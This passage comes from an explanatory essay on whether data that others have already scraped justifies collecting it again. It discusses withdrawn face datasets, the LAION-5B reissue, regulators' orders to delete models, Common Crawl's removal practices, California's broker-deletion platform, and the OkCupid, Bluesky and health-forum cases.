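Scaling this up to all the papers suggests roughly 270 uses of the first dataset and 365 of the second in the year after they were withdrawn. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers could not find every derived dataset. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan noted in an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, that many of the papers using DukeMTMC appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences.

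Some of those users may not have known that anything was wrong. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's website simply stopped working. One of the dataset's creators did apologise for breaking the university's research rules, but not through the dataset's official channels.

Copies also lost the original dataset's conditions of use. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but 18 of 21 repositories that offered models trained on it had licences that permitted commercial use. In online discussions, developers told each other that limits on a dataset did not apply to models trained on it, arguing that it would be very inconvenient if they did.

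The study can't show that withdrawal is futile, because nobody knows how many researchers would have used the datasets if they had stayed up. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. That suggests a decline, but the search method was different, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier 21.

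Some critics of these datasets don't want them withdrawn. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that found pornographic and racist material in the image dataset LAION-400M, argues that retraction does little about the underlying problems and makes it harder for researchers to examine them. It favours a stricter licence that would limit use outside research. Such a licence would preserve the evidence, but the licences on the face datasets did not stop commercial use.

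### What the reissue of LAION-5B fixed

The same German nonprofit withdrew a later and larger dataset, LAION-5B, more decisively. The dataset consisted of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to images that showed, or probably showed, child sexual abuse. LAION took its datasets offline the same day (LAION, 2023). After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that the GDPR requires such data to be deleted immediately.

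On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. Child protection groups had supplied digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so LAION could remove the matching links without anyone opening them. It removed 2,236 links this way, though many probably no longer worked. It also removed all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information, though it could confirm this for only some of them.

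The new version left out about 65 million entries in total, mostly because software had rated them as likely to be sexual. Because it left out so many, anyone with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new one without learning which entries led to illegal images. LAION urged everyone who still had the old version to clean it this way or replace it.

The cleaning removed only about 1% of the entries. LAION corrected specific faults that other people had reported, but it didn't ask the people in the remaining pictures whether they wanted to be included. A user can rely on the reissue to avoid known abuse images, but can't treat it as evidence that anyone consented.

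The cleaned dataset couldn't change models that developers had already trained. Thiel's report recommended that people stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Runway removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face around the time of the reissue. LAION's Hugging Face page for part of the cleaned dataset lists models trained on it, but some date from October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version existed, so they must have used the original.

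### How authorities treat a tainted source

In its December 2024 Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) set out what should happen when a developer has broken the GDPR by training a model on personal data without a legal basis. Suppose a start-up unlawfully scrapes posts and trains a chatbot on them, and the chatbot can still reveal personal details.

Regulators can fine the start-up or order it to erase the unlawful part of its dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. If the start-up runs the chatbot itself, an order to erase the data would also stop it from using that data in the chatbot. If it relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test.

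If a bank buys the chatbot, the bank is responsible for its own use of the personal data in it, even though someone else did the scraping. Regulators should ask whether the bank checked appropriately that the developer had not trained the chatbot unlawfully. The bank should find out where the data came from, whether it came from a security breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check may need to be more thorough if the chatbot poses a greater risk to the people in the training data.

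The result is different if the start-up removes all personal data from the model before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, and the EDPB says the earlier unlawfulness should not affect its use. Merely claiming that the model is anonymous isn't enough, and regulators can still act against the original scraping. But a company could in principle keep a valuable product that it built by breaking the law. Butt would say that the company still owes something to the people whose data it used.

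National law can be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code prohibits using data processed in breach of the rules.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data on tens of millions of Facebook users, to destroy any algorithms it had derived from the data. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum, which had misled customers about its face-recognition technology, agreed to delete the models it had trained on their pictures. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the company had to give up "the fruits of its deception".

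Later settlements used the same remedy. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the doorbell-camera company Ring agreed to delete models built from customers' videos that its staff should not have viewed. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed the same year to delete face-recognition models and to tell outside companies that had received its data to delete theirs.

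These orders take away the reward for unlawful collection, which a fine may not do if the model is worth more than the fine. They do not settle what a company may keep if it merely downloaded a public dataset in good faith, because each company subject to these orders was accused of its own misconduct.

### Pirated books and fair use

*Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) is closer to the case of someone taking what others have already copied, though it concerns copyright, not privacy. Between 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online collections that others had assembled. It later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw the paper away. A group of authors sued.

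In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's different uses of books. He held that training language models on them was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and compared it to people reading books and then writing new ones. He also held that scanning books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Willison quotes the judge's remark that Anthropic kept the pirated copies "even after deciding it would not use them to train its AI". The fact that anyone could have downloaded the same books from the pirate sites did not excuse Anthropic. Nor did buying some of the books later, although Alsup thought that it might reduce the damages.

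In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A court could have awarded up to $150,000 a book. The settlement states that Anthropic did not use these copies of the books to train its commercially released models.

Because of the settlement, no higher court will review Alsup's reasoning in this case, and other judges may disagree with it. His reasoning also has little bearing on posts that contain personal details, because copyright protects the author of a text. A woman whose illness appears in someone else's blog post would have no copyright claim, however the blogger obtained the story. Even if a developer wins on fair use or pays for every text it uses, it may still break privacy law or expose the people described in those texts.

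### Five checks before using an existing dataset

A would-be user can work through five checks, starting with those most likely to rule a dataset out.

1. Trace the origin. Find out who collected the data, from which websites, when and under what conditions. Look for security breaches, material from behind a login, and findings by regulators or courts. If the people concerned agreed to this kind of use, there is no wrong to benefit from, and the remaining checks are much easier to pass. If a seller won't say where the data came from, buy something else.

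2. Look for withdrawals. Search for the dataset's name together with words such as "retracted" and "removed", and do the same for any larger dataset it came from. Use the newest version, and delete anything that the creators have deleted. If a dataset has vanished without explanation, ask its creators why. Researchers sometimes have good reason to study a withdrawn dataset, for instance to find out why a widely used model is biased, but they can do so on a secure server without passing the data on.

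3. Ask whether the use would pay for more collection. A single free download usually does little to fund another crawl, though publishers may cite their download numbers to win support. A subscription with monthly updates pays for 12 new collections a year, so the customer can't claim to be using only what was already there. Another customer might take their place, but that doesn't make the updates old data.

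4. Compare the new purpose with the original one. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photos released in 2007 for academic tests of face recognition, later became a way to advertise products. Peng and colleagues found that companies had submitted only 3 of the 38 test results added to its website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. The photos were the same, but by then the technology worked well enough to sell to the police. A user who changes the purpose has to justify the change, even if nobody objected to the original use.

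5. Make sure objections can take effect. Someone who asks the original collector to remove her posts will expect later users to remove them too, so arrange to receive the collector's deletions. The EDPB recommends in its 2026 draft that developers who obtain a scraped dataset tell people how to contact whoever scraped it. Its 2024 opinion also suggests waiting for a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object while it is still easy to remove their posts.

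The last check can conflict with other precautions. If the student deletes every name and account identifier from her file, she protects the people in it from strangers, but she may not be able to find someone's posts when they ask her to remove them. She could let people send her the text or web address of a post and search for that. If she keeps the addresses for this purpose, she should store them separately from the posts and never publish the list.

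## Test the claim that refusing and deleting are now pointless

Many collectors think it is futile to let people remove their posts, as the student does with her file. They say that once others hold copies, nobody gains from deleting one copy or refusing the next crawl.

There is good evidence that deleting a post often fails to remove copies that have already been collected. But a person who can't get an old post out of a dataset may still be able to keep the next one out by refusing collection.

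### What nobody can call back

When a woman takes down a photo, the copies on strangers' hard drives remain, and she has no way to find out who has them. Public archives are easier to identify but not always easier to change.

In November 2025, Common Crawl, the nonprofit web archive, was in a public dispute over whether it had removed articles that several news publishers had asked it to take down. Common Crawl said it complied with such requests, but Reisner (2025) concluded that it did not in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, an investigation for The Atlantic. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, a search of the public index for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained New York Times articles.

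Reisner also estimated that the archive held millions of articles from news organisations, including some that charge readers. Many news sites send the whole article to the browser and then run code that hides it from nonsubscribers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the full text. When Reisner asked the archive's director, Rich Skrenta, about publishers who had objected, he answered, "You shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if you didn't want it there.

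In a reply published on 4 November, Skrenta denied the accusation of lying to publishers. He wrote that the archive's file format does not allow editing after publication without breaking the files' integrity. He said Common Crawl hides a publisher's pages in its index on request and also leaves them out of later crawls. He added that nobody there had ever claimed the work was instantaneous or complete.

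Both sides therefore accept that the old files still contain the articles, but they disagree about whether Common Crawl was honest about it. A publisher who saw "no captures" would naturally have thought the articles were gone, so Reisner's complaint about the index is fair even if nobody meant to deceive. The fixed format is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. LAION replaced its entire image dataset and gave users a way to clean their old copies, and Common Crawl could presumably publish corrected files too, at some expense. It could not make anyone who had downloaded the old ones use them. If Common Crawl does as it says, a removal request does keep a publisher's articles out of later crawls and any dataset that developers build on them.

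Trained models are even harder to correct. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly in response to each piece of text, so the finished model has no separate entry for one person that the developer could delete. The developer can train a new model without her posts, which is expensive, or add a filter that stops the existing one from repeating them. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the European Data Protection Board accepts this limit in its draft guidelines on scraping. It criticises the board for still letting filters count in a developer's favour, although the data stays in the model. It contrasts this with a search engine, which can remove a result for one person on request in a way that anyone can check.

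That is a good reason not to describe filtering as deletion. But a filter may still protect someone. If it always stops a chatbot from revealing Peter W.'s phone number, strangers can't get the number from that chatbot. The protection ends if the filter fails, or if someone obtains the model and runs it without the filter.

Data is hard to remove from a trained model, which is also a reason to object early. Before training, a developer can leave out a post by deleting a line from a file. Developers train new models frequently, so a deletion too late for this year's model may be in time for the next one.

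### Why collectors keep coming back

Collectors keep returning to pages they have already visited, which suggests that old copies don't meet their needs. Common Crawl had already visited about two-thirds of the addresses in its August 2026 crawl, which means it made roughly 1.4 billion repeat visits in two weeks. AI companies' own crawlers have also become more active. Cloudflare reported that requests from GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, rose by 305% between May 2024 and May 2025.

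AI companies visit some web pages to answer a user's question rather than to collect training data. When someone asks a chatbot about this morning's news, or about a person they are due to meet, the service may fetch pages on the spot. Cloudflare counts these visits separately. In the year to mid-2025 they made up only about 2% of AI crawling, compared with 80% for training and 18% for search indexes, but they grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

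A live fetch returns the page as it is now. If a woman persuades her sports club to take her phone number off its website, a chatbot that fetches the page afterward won't find the number there, even if archives still have the old version. Blocking a training crawler does not stop live fetches, because companies generally use separate programs with separate names for the two jobs.

Data brokers also keep collecting. Acxiom says it has profiles of roughly 95% of American adults, according to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026). The reporters found that the files grow constantly, though a company that already had everything on nearly everyone could stop buying data. They also found that much of the content is wrong, including six different guesses about one person's age in the same file.

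These repeat visits show that collectors value fresh data. A particular person may still gain nothing by refusing, since a crawler may return for other people's pages and find nothing new on hers. Whether she gains depends on how quickly the facts about her change.

### How fast an address list goes out of date

Suppose a company copies the home addresses of a million people and never updates them. If a share *m* of the people move each year, and the share stays constant, then:

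share of addresses still right after *t* years = (1 − *m*)ᵗ

In the early 2020s, the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey found that around 8% of people had moved in the previous year. The bureau's larger American Community Survey put the rate at around 12%.

| Age of the list | Still right if 8% move each year | Still right if 12% move each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 92% | 88% |
| 5 years | 66% | 53% |
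| 10 years | 43% | 28% |

At the lower rate, about 341,000 of the million addresses are wrong after five years, and a new collection corrects them. The company's claim that it is only gathering what others gathered five years ago is therefore true for about 659,000 of the million people.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to move, which makes old lists look less accurate than they are. Suppose half the people on a list are renters who move at a rate of 14% a year and half are homeowners who move at 2%. The average in the first year is still 8%, but after ten years 52% of the addresses are right, rather than the 43% the formula predicts, because most of the homeowners haven't moved. An old copy of the list may stay accurate for decades for people who rarely move.

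The people who gain most from refusing a new collection are those who have moved, like the woman who left a violent partner.

Employers, phone numbers and relationships also change, though at different speeds. A date of birth doesn't change, and neither does the text of an old post, even if its author no longer holds the opinion. Existing copies of this fixed information stay accurate, so refusing a new collection helps only if those copies are hard to find or lack something the collection would add.

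### What blocking crawlers has achieved

Website owners began to refuse AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that appear in AI training datasets. Within about a year, robots.txt files had put at least 5% of the text in C4, Google's 2019 dataset, completely off limits. Among C4's most actively maintained sources, such as news sites, the figure was at least 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4.

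These figures show how much of C4 could no longer be re-collected by a crawler that respects sites' refusals, which is a loss to anyone who wants an up-to-date version. The refusals continued after that study. By late 2025, according to the article excerpted by Slashdot, Common Crawl's crawler had become the scraper most widely blocked by the top 1,000 websites.

Not every crawler obeys robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) used web logs from the researchers' own institution to examine how bots responded to different instructions. Bots were less likely to follow stricter instructions, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, estimated that 13% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025,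 up from 3% at the end of 2024.

TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but the rise is large. Its percentage, however, measures the share of requests, not the share of crawlers that disobey. A crawler that obeys the file makes few requests or none, so it hardly appears in the count. If half of all crawlers obeyed a total ban and half ignored it, nearly every request for a banned page would come from the second half.

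Robots.txt therefore still works against collectors who choose to respect it. Common Crawl, whose archive supplies many other collectors, says it respects the file. A website owner who wants to keep out the rest needs a technical barrier, such as a login or a service that detects and blocks bots. People who post on social networks can lock their accounts, if the network allows it, or choose a smaller audience.

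### One request to more than 600 brokers

A site's owner can refuse a crawler, but data brokers get most of their material elsewhere. Until recently, Californians who wanted brokers to delete their data had to write to each one separately, and few did. Bloomberg Government found that close to 150 brokers, about a quarter of those registered in the state, reported in their latest disclosures that they had received no deletion requests from Californians.

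On 1 January 2026 California opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which sends one request to every registered broker. A resident enters details such as an email address and phone number, and can add a phone's advertising identifier or a car's identification number. DROP converts each detail into a scrambled code. According to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*, brokers have had to check the platform at least once every 45 days since 1 August. They scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches, so a broker that has no record of someone doesn't learn who she is from her request.

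CalPrivacy (2026) counted more than 345,000 requests by mid-July, before brokers had to process any. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that by early October, about two months after processing began, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by 24 November more than 600,000 people were using the platform and had each obtained more than 200 deletions on average.

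The users are only about 1.5% of Californians, but some of them had probably never written to a broker before. This suggests that they hadn't done so because of the effort involved or digital resignation, not because they didn't care.

Deletion lowers the risk much more when many brokers do it. In the earlier example of 50 organisations, the yearly chance of at least one breach was 63.6%. If one of them deletes its copy, the chance falls by only 0.7 percentage points, but if 33 do, it falls to 29%. The collectors' argument is therefore strong when one person writes to a single holder, but much weaker when a system reaches hundreds of holders together.

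DROP also addresses the complaint that deleted data soon comes back. Justin Sherman, a scholar in residence at EPIC, told Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales* that some brokers warn people who opt out that they will probably "repopulate" the data in a few weeks. The people-search company Spokeo says that a person's details may reappear without notice when it receives new public records. A DROP request, by contrast, stays in force. The broker must keep just enough information to recognise the person, so if it later buys her new address, it should find the match and delete the address at its next check. Mahoney (2026), who presented the system to Vermont's legislature for CalPrivacy, said the fine for failing to delete is $200 a day for each request, so a broker that ignored 10,000 valid requests would owe $2 million a day.

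Tobin's *The Fine Print* (2026), published on a privacy-app company's blog, pointed out that the platform's figures come from the brokers themselves. A broker reports "deleted" whether it removed one email address or a complete profile. It may keep data that the law exempts, data that the person gave it directly, and backup copies until it restores or uses them. Independent audits, which could test these reports, begin only in 2028. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) invited residents in June to help with an outside test of whether brokers comply.

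Two gaps matter especially to people who worry about being found by strangers. Information from public records is exempt, so a broker may keep selling an address it took from a property register. DROP also reaches only registered brokers. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* combined state registries into a list of more than 750 brokers and found hundreds missing from at least one registry, though some may have had no duty to register in every state.

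California has since passed a law that will soon stop other businesses from refusing residents' deletion requests on the grounds that the data came from somebody else (Appel, 2026, *New California law expands personal data deletion mandate for businesses*). The law may do little for public posts, however, if the state's privacy act continues to exempt information that people have made public.

### When people asked to see their files

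Outside California, most people still have to approach companies one at a time. To test how well that works, Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, asked volunteers to request their own data under new state privacy laws, and hundreds responded. *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data*, which it published in September 2026, reports that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil the requests.

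The organisation's staff examined more than 100 of the files that did arrive. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) describes the file Acxiom sent to Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit in Oregon. Its 58 pages covered her income, education, shopping and charitable giving, and listed dozens of companies that had bought data or inferences about her. She said much of the file was incorrect.

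The volunteers were not a random sample, and they asked for access to their data, not deletion. A broker might fail to send someone her file and still delete it when told to. But a company that mishandles access requests may also mishandle deletion requests, so the result is a reason to be cautious about DROP's self-reported totals.

Earlier research found similar problems. van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) sent access requests to all 543 brokers then registered in California, and more than 40% never replied. A review of the 522 brokers registered in 2025, summarised by Stanford (2026), found that 64% made requests harder than necessary, for example with confusing websites or several forms. The drop from more than 40% to a third is not evidence of improvement, because the studies covered different companies and counted different failures.

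A failure rate of a third matters more to some people than to others. Someone who wants fewer scam calls benefits when two-thirds of the brokers drop her number. Someone hiding from a stalker may benefit very little, because the stalker needs only one broker that still sells her address.

### How long each protection lasts

What refusal or deletion can still achieve depends mainly on whether the fact will change and on who has it.

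| Data | What still helps | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Posts not yet written | A locked account or a smaller audience | Until someone who can see the post copies it |
| A current address or phone number | Broker deletion, and removal from live pages | Until a public record or an unregistered broker supplies it again |
| An old address | Refusing new collection, so that nobody updates it | As long as the new address stays out of circulation |
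| An old public post | Deleting the original, which stops live fetches and later crawls | Permanently for new copies, but old copies remain |
| A post in a trained model's data | A filter now, and removal before the next training run | A filter helps while it works, and removal helps if no other copy gets in |
| A birth date or other fixed fact | Deletion, if the remaining copies are hard to find | Until someone publishes it in searchable form |

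Refusing and deleting protect people most when the data does not exist yet or will go out of date, and least when it is a permanent fact that anyone can find with a quick search. A collector may truthfully tell a woman that she can no longer remove a ten-year-old post from a public archive, but that does not justify refusing to leave her out of next month's crawl, which he can still do.

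## Three collections judged by the same questions

Whether earlier collection excuses a new one depends on the details of both, so it helps to put the same questions to every proposal:

1. Is the factual claim true of this particular material, in a form that strangers can use?
2. What does the new collection add?
3. Who bears the added harm, and who benefits?
4. Did the people concerned accept this use, or did they only know it might happen?
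5. Can they still withdraw?
6. Would an existing source do?

If the factual claim is false, the collection may still be justified, but the collector needs another reason. Whether the collection is legal must be checked separately.

### The OkCupid profiles

Between November 2014 and March 2015, the Danish students Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær scraped the dating site OkCupid with software that Oliver Nordbjerg helped write. According to Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published*, they chose people who had answered many of the site's multiple-choice questions, which covered topics such as drug use and whether the user would like to be tied up during sex. In May 2016 they posted the results on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share data. The file included the usernames, ages, genders and locations of 68,371 people, with their answers to about 2,600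 questions.

When asked on Twitter whether he had anonymised the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." The same argument appears in the draft paper, which states that the data "are or were already publicly available", so the release "merely presents it in a more useful form", as quoted by Hackett (2016), in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users*.

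The claim was only partly true. A Google search could find many users' photos, ages, sexual orientation and profile text, but a visitor had to log in and answer a question to read someone else's answer to it. The students did not collect the photos, and they forgot the profile text, as they admit in *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset* (Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær, 2016), a defence of the project. The file therefore left out two of the most public parts of a profile and consisted mostly of answers that the login had protected. The word "were" in the draft paper also matters, because more than a year passed between the scraping and the release, and people who closed their accounts in that time were still in the file.

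Other people had scraped OkCupid before. The students list examples going back to 2011 and mention a website that apparently sold OkCupid data, but they add that, as far as they knew, nobody else had made such data publicly available. One earlier scraper wanted to find himself better dates and kept his copy private, so other people couldn't use it to look up a colleague.

Mic's *70,000 OkCupid Users' Data Has Been Published* defended the file as "a convenient collection of information that was already available by inconvenient means." The description is fair, but the inconvenience had protected people. Before the release, a curious colleague would have needed an account and the right username, and would have had to answer hundreds of questions to see the user's answers to them.

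Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, tweeted that he could link the real names of more than 10,000 of the users to their sexual preferences and histories with 90% accuracy. That would be about one user in seven, though his figure was an estimate, not the result of a published test. At that accuracy, about 1,000 of every 10,000 matches would be wrong, and some people would have a stranger's sexual history attached to their name.

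In their FAQ, the students explain that someone could identify users by using face recognition to match profile photos to Facebook accounts. But they kept the usernames partly so that researchers could go back for the missing profile text, and anyone who did that could also collect the photos. They later said they also kept the usernames so that the file could be combined with other OkCupid datasets.

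The users bore nearly all the risk. They came from a few dozen countries, and being identified as gay is much more dangerous in some than in others. The immediate benefit to science was small. According to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), Kirkegaard said none of the paper's findings were new, because he had chosen them to test the dataset.

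The students' best argument is that users had accepted that others could see their answers. OkCupid's terms warned that anything users submitted "might potentially be publicly accessible", and users could mark any answer as private. Most did not, and the students could not see the answers of those who did. This is good evidence that people were willing to let other members read their answers, but not that they would have shown them to everybody. Michael Zimmer, who had criticised the Facebook study in 2010 for the same defence, made this objection on the radio. He said that by "public" Kirkegaard really meant "visible to other users who happen to also create a profile", as quoted in CIPR's *Zimmer Discusses OkCupid Data Release and Ethics of Big Data Research*. Zimmer's *Wired Editorial* calls the claim that data is already public an "all-too-familiar refrain" that people use to avoid difficult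 ethical questions.

Users could not withdraw once the file was out. Within a day of learning about the file, the Open Science Framework had the students put it behind a password, and removed it the day after that. OkCupid then filed a copyright claim. By then people had downloaded the file more than 500 times, according to Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*. In July 2021, Spyder IDE (2021) posted a copy with all 68,371 records on the data-sharing site Figshare as *OKCupid Datasets*.

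The students reply that the Internet Archive keeps old web pages indefinitely anyway. But the archive's crawler does not open a dating account and answer questions, so the archive probably did not have the answers.

A better source already existed for some purposes. In 2015 Albert Kim and colleagues had published 59,946 profiles of people in and around San Francisco. According to OpenML, which hosts a version of the data, OkCupid's president had given permission, though that is not the same as permission from the users. The data was enough for a statistics class, but not for the students' main example, a test of cognitive ability built from 14 of the site's questions.

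The argument fails in this case, and it would still fail if the usernames had been removed. If answers were independent and evenly split, 20 yes-or-no questions would have about 1.05 million equally likely combinations of answers, or 15 for every person in the file. A former partner who remembered 20 of someone's answers could probably find that person's record and read the rest.

If the students had kept the file to themselves, stored it securely and published only their statistics, they would have been one of several private scrapers, and they could have argued with some justification that they added very little harm. People could still dispute whether they should have asked first.

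### The Bluesky posts

Daniel van Strien had a better claim that his material was public. The million Bluesky posts he collected came from a feed anyone could read without logging in. He withdrew the file and apologised in November 2024. Hugging Face then left a page open for discussion, where he wrote that he had gone about it "in the wrong way" and liked the idea of letting people decide whether to take part.

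The user who opened *Discussion about dataset removal*, tobiasdrundridge, disliked being "treated like a resource" and did not object on legal grounds. Another participant answered that every public website ends up in datasets anyway, and that this one would at least have helped open research instead of secretive companies. That is a reasonable point about who benefits, since most academics cannot afford to build what a large AI company has. But a file published for researchers is also available to everyone else, including those companies.

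Van Strien's file was the first known public one to identify the authors. The three larger files, the biggest with 298 million posts, came later. The first appeared within 24 hours, according to Yan. 404 Media found at least six more. People made all these files in response to van Strien's, so they cannot be the earlier collection that excuses it.

His file made little difference for posts still online, since a stranger could read them on their authors' profiles. It made more difference for posts that users later deleted, because it kept them. Some later datasets also add information that nobody posted. *PolitiSky24* (2025) labels users' political stances, and its makers warn that people could misuse the labels for profiling or harassment.

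Whether the larger copies weakened the objection to the next file depends on which posts that file contains. Republishing the same 298 million posts while the original file is still online adds little. But *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. At that rate, 298 million posts are about 80 days' worth, and van Strien's million are about six and a half hours' worth. None of the 2024 files contains posts written since then, or any posts by people who joined later, so they provide almost no justification for a new file of recent posts.

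The researchers' own collection shows that collecting new data can be justified without arguing that others have already scraped everything. In a related study, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers read 1,000 randomly chosen posts and judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as Bluesky's moderators had labelled. This is useful for users to know, and data collected in 2024 could not have shown how moderation worked in 2025.

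The evidence on acceptance is mixed. Bluesky tells users that it is "an open and public network", but it had also said that it did not train generative AI on their posts and did not intend to. Although Bluesky was speaking only for itself, people who had left X because of its AI training could easily have thought that their posts would not be used to train AI.

Slashdot reported that in March 2025 Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, argued for more consent on the premise that AI companies were "already scraping public data from across the web". Bluesky proposed letting each user declare whether others may use their posts for generative AI, bulk datasets, archives or links to other networks. If a user chooses nothing, the setting is "undefined" and collectors decide for themselves, according to Fediverse Report. The technology writer Molly White called it a good proposal but noted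 that it relies on scrapers to respect users' choices. In April 2026 the developer ngerakines published a more detailed scheme, in which a user could refuse training but let a chatbot consult their posts. The plans in Bluesky's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) do not mention the original proposal.

Withdrawing is also still hard. Users can ask apps not to show their posts to people who are logged out, but the setting comes with the warning that "This does not make your account private" (quoted in *Bluesky Firehose Explained*, wiert.me, 2026). *Bluesky Attie AI Now Generates Games Polls and Websites* (Chen, 2026) reports that support for private data was in early testing in October, with a wider release planned for the end of 2026. Until it arrives, "Then don't post" describes users' choice fairly accurately, and so narrow a choice is weak evidence of consent.

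Other researchers have collected data with more care. *A Blue Start* (2025) maps who follows whom on Bluesky, with account identifiers removed and timestamps shortened to dates. Ethics boards at two universities waived the consent requirement, and the researchers say that asking every user would arguably have threatened privacy more than the collection did. That may be true, because they would have needed a way to contact everyone. It is a weaker argument against offering an opt-out, which came with the anonymised set of 235 million posts. Van Strien could also have pointed many machine learning researchers to that set instead of making his own.

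The argument fails for van Strien's file and works mainly for exact repeats of the later ones. Removing the names would have helped less than it seems, since anyone could search for a distinctive sentence and find its author. The verdict on added harm would be different if he had published only the addresses of the posts, because the file itself would have revealed very little. Researchers would have had to fetch each post from the network, and any post its author had deleted by then would have been missing. People who object to AI training would still have had a complaint.

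### A health forum with an old crawl

The last case is imaginary, so its numbers are known. Members of a public health forum have written 50,000 posts. An old public crawl holds 30,000 of them, and members have since deleted 3,000 of those. The live site now has 47,000 posts, and 20,000 of them (about 43%) are not in the crawl.

A collector who says that most of the forum has already been scraped is right, but that does not settle which copy to use:

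| What the collector does | Posts obtained | Posts not in the old crawl | Deleted posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes the live site | 47,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Reuses the crawl unchanged | 30,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Reuses the crawl without the deleted posts | 27,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Combines the crawl with a new scrape | 50,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 |

Scraping leaves out the deleted posts but copies 20,000 posts that the crawl missed. Reusing the crawl copies nothing new but overrides the decisions of up to 3,000 people who deleted posts. The collector can avoid both problems by checking which of the 30,000 addresses still work, without saving the pages, and dropping the rest.

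Suppose a linguist wants to know how patients describe pain and will publish only word counts. If 2% of posts contain a certain word, she can estimate that share to within about 0.17 percentage points from 27,000 posts, or 0.13 from 47,000. The extra 20,000 posts would hardly improve her study, so she should use the crawl without the deleted posts.

The argument succeeds for her because anyone can already download the same posts, she adds no facts about any member, and a table of common words exposes nobody. She should leave out words that only a few people used, since a rare diagnosis or a surname might identify someone. She never asked the members for permission, but they lose almost nothing from her study, and she excluded posts that had been deleted before she checked.

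Respecting the deletions may make her figure slightly less accurate, because people may be more likely to delete their most painful posts. If the word appears in 5% of the deleted posts and 2% of the others, the full crawl would give 2.3%, so her figure would be 0.3 points lower. That difference is larger than the sampling error, and she should mention it when she publishes.

The verdict would reverse if she printed whole sentences as examples. A reader could search for a sentence and find the member who wrote it, so she would need that member's permission. If she instead wanted to know how patients talk about a drug that came out after the crawl, the crawl would be useless to her and she would need recent posts. She could still make a good case for scraping those posts, counting the words and deleting her copy, but the case would rest on the value of the study and her precautions, not on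 the earlier crawl.

Now suppose a firm wants to build a searchable profile of each member and sell access to employers and insurers. It can truthfully say that the crawl is public and that anyone could do the same, but it would be putting each member's posts on one page under their username, with the illnesses and medicines they mention. If the forum has 2,000 members, that is an average of 25 posts each, perhaps written over many years and in many different discussions. The profiles would harm the members and benefit people they never meant to tell.

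The firm would have a commercial reason to combine the crawl with a new scrape, because neither alone would contain all 50,000 posts. Comparing the two would also show something neither shows by itself: which 3,000 posts members had later deleted, and an employer might well read those first.

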